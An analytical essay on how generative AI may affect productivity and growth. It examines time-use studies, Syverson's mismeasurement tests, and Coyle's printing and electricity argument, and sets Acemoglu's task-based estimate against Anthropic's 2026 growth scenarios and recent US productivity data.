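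Google's software removed identifying details, separated work conversations from non-work ones, and grouped similar conversations. It then matched each group to an activity in the American Time Use Survey, in which a representative sample of people describe how they spent one full day. For the United States, Iscenko and colleagues compared each activity's share of non-work conversations with its share of people's time, excluding work and sleep. An activity that takes up 2% of people's time and 10% of their conversations is over-represented by a factor of five.

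By this measure, education was over-represented by a factor of about 5.8, professional and personal care services by more than seven, and government services and civic obligations, which include taxes, licences and jury duty, by almost 20. Eating and drinking was under-represented by a factor of about 18. In their September article, Coyle and colleagues put the rate for government and civic tasks "several orders of magnitudes" above people's use of time, but a factor of 20 is just over one order of magnitude.

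The results suggest that people use AI for the kind of chore Coyle has in mind. Americans spend an average of six working days a year on government bureaucracy, according to Annie Lowrey's book *The Time Tax*, which Coyle cites in her October column. Coyle complains that governments have mostly used AI to cut their own costs rather than to save citizens' time. In the Google data, around half of the conversations about government took place outside office hours, when no official would have been available to answer questions.

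But the share of conversations doesn't measure time saved. One person might ask a single question about a tax form and finish it in ten minutes, while another asks twenty and gives up, yet the second person adds more to the total. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show whether users achieved what they wanted. People also spend so little of an average day dealing with government that a modest number of questions produces a very large ratio.

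They had no data on how much time AI saves, so they assumed various percentages and calculated what the savings would be worth. The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on household work such as cooking, shopping and childcare. If AI saved 0.5% of that, or a little over five minutes a week, the time would be worth $14.9 billion a year across the country, at a wage of $12.02 an hour. A saving of 5% would be worth about $149 billion.

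Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, come closer to measuring how people spend their time, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used browsing habits from before its release to predict which households would find it useful. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as studying and looking for work.

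They infer from this that adopters became 76% to 176% more efficient at productive online tasks, which would shorten a given task by 43% to 64%. That inference relies heavily on a model of how households divide their time, because browsing records do not show what people got done. The records also exclude phones and everything people do offline. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so the extra leisure cannot simply have come from cutting that time.

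### What Coyle would measure instead

In her March 2025 Bloomberg article, which the Bennett School of Public Policy summarised, Coyle argued that time spent, "how much and by whom", is a more useful way to trace AI's effect on productivity, because process innovation has mostly let workers do things faster. Time-use data would capture what GDP misses in the probate example, where 30 unpaid hours replace 100 paid ones. But providing a service faster does not always improve it, particularly when the service is a conversation with a nurse or a teacher. Coyle allows for this in her comment in the Google report, where she notes that productivity can also improve through quality.

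To track changes inside firms, Coyle and Poquiz want labour surveys to record which tasks people do, how long each takes and what technology they use. For example, a newspaper might use AI to draft routine stories and keep a smaller team of journalists to check them. Official figures would show fewer journalists but not that the job had changed from writing to editing. Coyle and Poquiz also suggest collecting data on how long firms' processes take from start to finish. Corrado would add statistics on business functions, such as marketing or transport, to show which parts of a firm AI is changing.

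In her October 2025 column, Coyle complained that even basic facts were missing, such as how many companies used generative AI, in which sectors and for what. The ONS surveys have since supplied some of these facts for Britain. Official data can still be slow to appear. The US Census Bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 and published the answers in April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* Time-use data should become easier to compare between countries, because the 2025 System of National Accounts includes standards for measuring unpaid household production and how people allocate their time, as ESCoE's *Rethinking economic measurement* notes.

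AI companies own much of the most useful data. Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute that sharing it ought to be part of their "social license to operate", since governments are cutting their statistical agencies' funding. Google's study is an example of what companies can offer, but Google decided which products to include and allows only a small team of researchers to see the final data. Coyle and Poquiz propose partnerships in which companies would share anonymised data with statistical agencies under agreed rules. That would be better, although the companies would still have to agree to it.

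### Whether the missing output is large

Economists had a similar argument about the slowdown in American productivity after 2004. Labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015, as smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that much of the slowdown was an illusion, because statisticians were failing to count the benefits of the new products. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated that, to explain the whole slowdown, the statistics would have had to miss at least $2.7 trillion of output in 2015, or about $8,400 per person.

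Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the error has grown, because statisticians have always missed some output. If they had missed half a percentage point of growth every year, true growth would have fallen from 3.3% to 1.8%, a slowdown as large as the measured one.

Syverson found little sign that mismeasurement had grown enough to explain the productivity slowdown. Productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those where people bought or produced more digital technology. The largest available estimate of the internet's benefit to people, even with a generous value placed on their time online, came to less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion in output. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, labour productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years.

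He also checked whether total incomes had grown faster than recorded output, as they might if firms paid workers to make products and then gave the products away. Incomes had been higher than output, but the gap began in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from profits rather than wages. Syverson did not consider any one of these tests decisive, but *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2017) lists three other studies, using different methods and data, that also found that mismeasurement could not explain the slowdown.

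Coyle's argument holds up against Syverson's tests, mainly because she claims less than the economists he was answering. When the Technology Policy Institute asked her whether mismeasurement explained weak productivity growth, she said "yes and no". His tests do not bear on her claims that official statistics are late and do not show how production is changing. He also accepts that people get substantial benefits that GDP was never meant to include.

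The objection does count against the idea that AI has already produced a boom that the statistics miss. In Google's most generous scenario, the time AI saves people at home is worth $149 billion a year. A survey-based estimate cited in the same report puts the total benefit to American consumers at about $172 billion in early 2026. Each is roughly 0.5% of American GDP, and the two overlap. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release, either would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

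Neither figure accounts for badly measured public services or for the quality of the AI that people and firms pay for, so the true gap could be larger. The British telecoms correction of 0.2 points a year from a single industry suggests that such errors can add up. Comparing countries, as Syverson did, would be a good way to look for them. If statisticians were missing large gains from AI, measured productivity should fall furthest short of expectations in the countries and industries that use AI most.

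## How much growth to expect: Coyle, Acemoglu and the high-growth scenarios

Coyle has published no forecast of AI's effect on growth, but other economists have, and their estimates differ greatly. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2024, expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to TFP growth. In the most dramatic of three scenarios that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, American GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030. Only a small part of the gap comes from comparing TFP with GDP.

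### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which came out in the journal Economic Policy in 2025, Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. If the changes are small, a result called Hulten's theorem gives the gain for the whole economy:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists the studies behind Acemoglu's inputs. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that AI could do or speed up about 20% of American job tasks. A 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, found that firms could profitably automate about 23% of the suitable tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% as the share of the economy's tasks that would use AI. Other research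 put the average saving in labour costs at about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the total cost of a task would fall by about 14.4%. AI would therefore save 0.66% of the economy's costs (4.6% × 14.4%), or 66 cents of every $100 spent.

The 0.66% is the total for ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that AI can learn easily. Many other tasks, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks reduces his estimate to about 0.55%.

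The 23% is the most doubtful input, because a firm that wants computer vision may have to commission a system for its own production line, whereas it can subscribe to a chatbot the same day. But even if firms used AI for every exposed task, Acemoglu's method would give only 2.9% over the decade, or about 0.3 points a year. A much larger gain would require more exposed tasks or bigger savings. Both have become more plausible since 2023, as AI systems have learned to do longer and harder work.

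Other critics object to what he leaves out. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important ones. For example, he does not count faster scientific research because he doubts it would matter much within ten years. His first draft put the gain at 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's blog post about that draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), called 0.71 percentage points a plausible estimate for a single year.

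Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since, and still puts the gain at about 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. In April 2026 he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*. But he does not regard the outcome as fixed. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he argued for using AI to create new tasks that complement people's skills, and warned that current incentives push companies away from this.

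### Anthropic's scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) start from the same multiplication. They estimate how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much it saves each time. The table converts their productivity gains into cost savings to make them comparable with Acemoglu's.

| | Acemoglu | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
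|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving each time | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% over ten years | 0.7% by 2030 | 3.1% by 2030 | 13.4% by 2030 |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | no comparable figure | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Years for GDP to double at that rate | no comparable figure | 29 | 13 | 4.5 |

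Without AI, they assume growth of 2% a year, which doubles GDP in about 35 years.

The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's estimate, except that the gain arrives by 2030. In the extreme scenario every input is at least twice as large, and because the formula multiplies them, the result is nearly twenty times as large. GDP grows faster than TFP because firms build more data centres and other equipment. TFP growth reaches 7.3% in the extreme scenario, and much of the remaining GDP growth comes from a capital stock 56% larger than without AI.

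The doubling times assume that growth continues at the rate for the single year to 2030. Korinek and colleagues do not extend the model beyond that year, partly because it leaves out robots. Even in the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. They call the scenarios illustrations rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people taking the higher scenarios seriously. TIME reported an earlier estimate by its researchers that then-current models would add 1.1% a year to TFP if the whole economy adopted them within a decade. That is about 17 times Acemoglu's figure.

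### Why a cheap technology shrinks

Coyle started from the Anthropic scenarios in her December 2026 talk. She complained that economists nearly always study AI from the supply side, asking how much more people could produce, and seldom ask what the extra output would be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting human needs and wants, and "solved problems are not the drivers of growth".

Coyle asked her audience to imagine a monk in 1450 who has just seen a printing press and might well predict that printing will drive growth from then on. Copying one illuminated manuscript took about two years, and within 50 years printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing changed the world, but it now makes up 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation makes up about 2%. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-19th century and less than half a second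 by the late 20th. She expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most thinking work as well as people can. As it makes that work cheap, its share of the economy will fall, and other activities will become relatively more valuable.

In an imaginary economy, for example, people spend £20 of every £100 on digital services and £80 on personal care. Productivity in digital services rises by 15% a year, so their price falls to about a quarter of its previous level every ten years. Productivity in care never rises. The whole economy's growth rate is then roughly 15% multiplied by the digital share of spending.

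What happens to the share depends on how strongly people switch to something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the price falls to a quarter of its earlier level and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy twice as much relative to care but spend half as much. At an elasticity of 2, they buy sixteen times as much relative to care and spend four times as much.

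| Year | Digital share, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Digital share, elasticity 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.0% | 20% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.7% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 0.9% | 80% | 12.0% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.5% | 94% | 14.1% |

So Coyle's argument holds only if the elasticity is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the share stays at 20% and growth stays at 3%. If it is above 1, growth speeds up. People want only so much light, so they spend little of their budget on it now that it is cheap. It is harder to say whether they want only so much of what AI can do, because AI can do so many different things. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 in their model, but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

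A technology can also have contributed a lot even if its share has shrunk. With an elasticity of 0.5, the imaginary economy is 47% richer after 30 years. Electricity's 2% share is roughly a measure of how much a further improvement in generation would add now (a 10% cut in its cost would be worth about 0.2% of GDP), not of how much poorer Britain would be without electricity. Coyle makes this distinction when she calls such technologies both fundamental and unimportant.

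### Acemoglu's shares and Coyle's

Coyle did not mention Acemoglu in the talk, so this comparison is not hers. Her argument and his estimate both involve shares, but of different things. Electricity's 2% is the share the economy spends on generating it, while Acemoglu's 4.6% is the share of all work that AI changes, across all industries. He also multiplies by today's shares, while she is interested in how they will change.

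Over Acemoglu's ten-year horizon, the difference hardly matters. If AI makes 4.6% of the economy's tasks 14.4% cheaper, an elasticity of 0.5 reduces their share only to about 4.3% and takes about 0.02 percentage points off the total gain. Coyle's argument is therefore no reason to prefer an estimate much below Acemoglu's, or one above it. The difference matters when costs fall far and keep falling, as they do in the high-growth scenarios.

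But the model behind those scenarios already includes the effect she describes. In Korinek and colleagues' equations, when the cost of a task falls to a quarter of the average, its share of spending halves. GDP growth still reaches 15.4% because AI keeps taking on new tasks, and their number rises much faster than each task's share of spending falls. Their figures imply that AI did about 1.4% of American work in mid-2026, and in the extreme scenario it does 30% by 2030.

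The main weakness in Coyle's use of history is that she looks at electricity and printing long after they spread. Their small shares of the economy today are weak evidence of how fast it grew while they were spreading. Coyle makes a good case that a boom from AI would eventually fade, but she doesn't show that it would be small or over by 2040.

### If AI does research or replaces most workers

Faster research challenges Coyle's argument more than cheaper office work does. In the imaginary economy, growth fades because productivity in care never rises. But it could start rising, say by 2% a year, if AI helped scientists find treatments that let people look after themselves for longer. Care takes up 97% of spending by year 30, so that rise would then add about 1.9 percentage points to growth, far more than the digital sector's 0.5.

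Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is "clearly immense", but says its effect on growth depends on how much the discoveries matter to people. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, give AI's work on protein structures and on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as examples of faster research. A new drug based on a protein structure would be worth a great deal to patients, but a mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP until somebody uses it to make something people want.

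Korinek and colleagues find a small effect from research for other reasons. In their model, research still needs physical work, such as running experiments, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. They say this is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model therefore cannot produce the runaway growth that some economists think possible, so its small estimate is not evidence against such growth.

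Coyle's argument depends on there being some valuable work that AI can't do, so it faces a different problem if AI replaces most workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI can reach only 20% of the economy, real income can rise by at most 56%, however cheap AI becomes. Income can rise more than sixfold if AI can reach 60% of the economy, and without limit if it can reach everything. Coyle suggests that human relationships will stay out of AI's reach. People may well go on paying for a human nurse or teacher, but that is a prediction about their tastes, which we can't test using the history of electricity.

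Simulations by the research organisation RAND compare a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. On average, annual GDP growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND presents this as an upper bound because the simulations assume that advanced AI systems are safe and that companies deploy them successfully. Even so, the average difference is much closer to the 3.4-point increase in Anthropic's substantial scenario than to the 13.4-point increase in its extreme one.

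The extreme scenario supports part of Coyle's prediction about scarcity. Wages in jobs that AI does not touch, such as building and electrical work, are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while wages for office and professional work are 11.5% lower. But total income from work hardly changes, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Value moves to what is scarce, which in the next few years could be computer chips as much as trust.

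Her complaint about the supply side is also partly justified here. Unemployment reaches 12% in this scenario, but Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs could spend less and reduce demand across the economy.

### The late 1990s and China

To give a sense of scale, Coyle said that the spread of broadband had added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5% a year. She appears to have taken this from *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000), but the one-point rise there was in the growth of output per hour between the first and second halves of the decade. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the rise to information technology, counting computers, software, communication equipment and more efficient production of computers. Broadband was at most a small part of that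 contribution.

GDP grew by "more than 4 percent" a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, and output per hour grew by about 2.75% a year. GDP growth peaked at 4.7% in 1999, according to Korinek and colleagues. Growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario would therefore be faster than in any year of the dot-com boom, while Coyle's comparison suggests it would be roughly the same as during the boom.

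Oliner and Sichel's work also shows how a technology's share can rise before it falls. In the early 1990s, they concluded that computers could not have added much to growth because they were still a small fraction of the capital stock. Then, while computers kept getting cheaper, firms bought so many that real investment in them more than quadrupled in four years, and their contribution to growth surged.

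Coyle compared the extreme scenario with the growth that turned China from a poor farming society into a high-technology economy in 25 years. The comparison understates how strange the scenario is. China's official growth rate averaged roughly 10% a year in its fastest decades, which multiplies an economy by about 11 in 25 years. The scenario's 15.4% would multiply it by about 36. China could also copy machines and methods that richer countries already had, whereas the United States would have to invent much of what it needed.

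### What the American figures show so far

American output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 3.6%, because it reports the third quarter's growth alone, expressed as an annual rate. The 2.1% rise is well above the 1.3% average for 2005–15 but below the pace of the late 1990s.

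Productivity has clearly improved, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. Output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Syverson (2026) thinks the timing makes it less likely that AI alone started the improvement, which began when investment in AI was still small. The rise in new businesses and job changes among Americans during the pandemic fits the timing better. He adds that AI could be contributing by now. Carollo and colleagues, who are on the Federal Reserve's staff, judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, but they expect it to become large and persistent.

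Erik Brynjolfsson took a different view of the same period, arguing in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains from AI were starting to show. He estimated that output per hour had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly twice the average of the previous decade. He said firms had been through the dip in the J-curve and were beginning to benefit from their earlier investment.

TFP gives him less support. It grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 1.5% in 2024 (FRED, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*), but only 0.8% in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). If firms were getting much more out of their AI systems, TFP growth should have picked up instead of halving. One year's figure proves little, though, and TFP can look too low while firms are in the dip of the J-curve. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but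 it did find gains of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 2026).

None of these figures can yet show which forecast is right. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in a series that can swing by several points from one quarter to the next. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI had raised American TFP by only about 0.3% in total by mid-2026, which is also too small to detect. Their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the productivity figures for 2026 would look much the same whether GDP growth later reached 2.4% or 15.4%.
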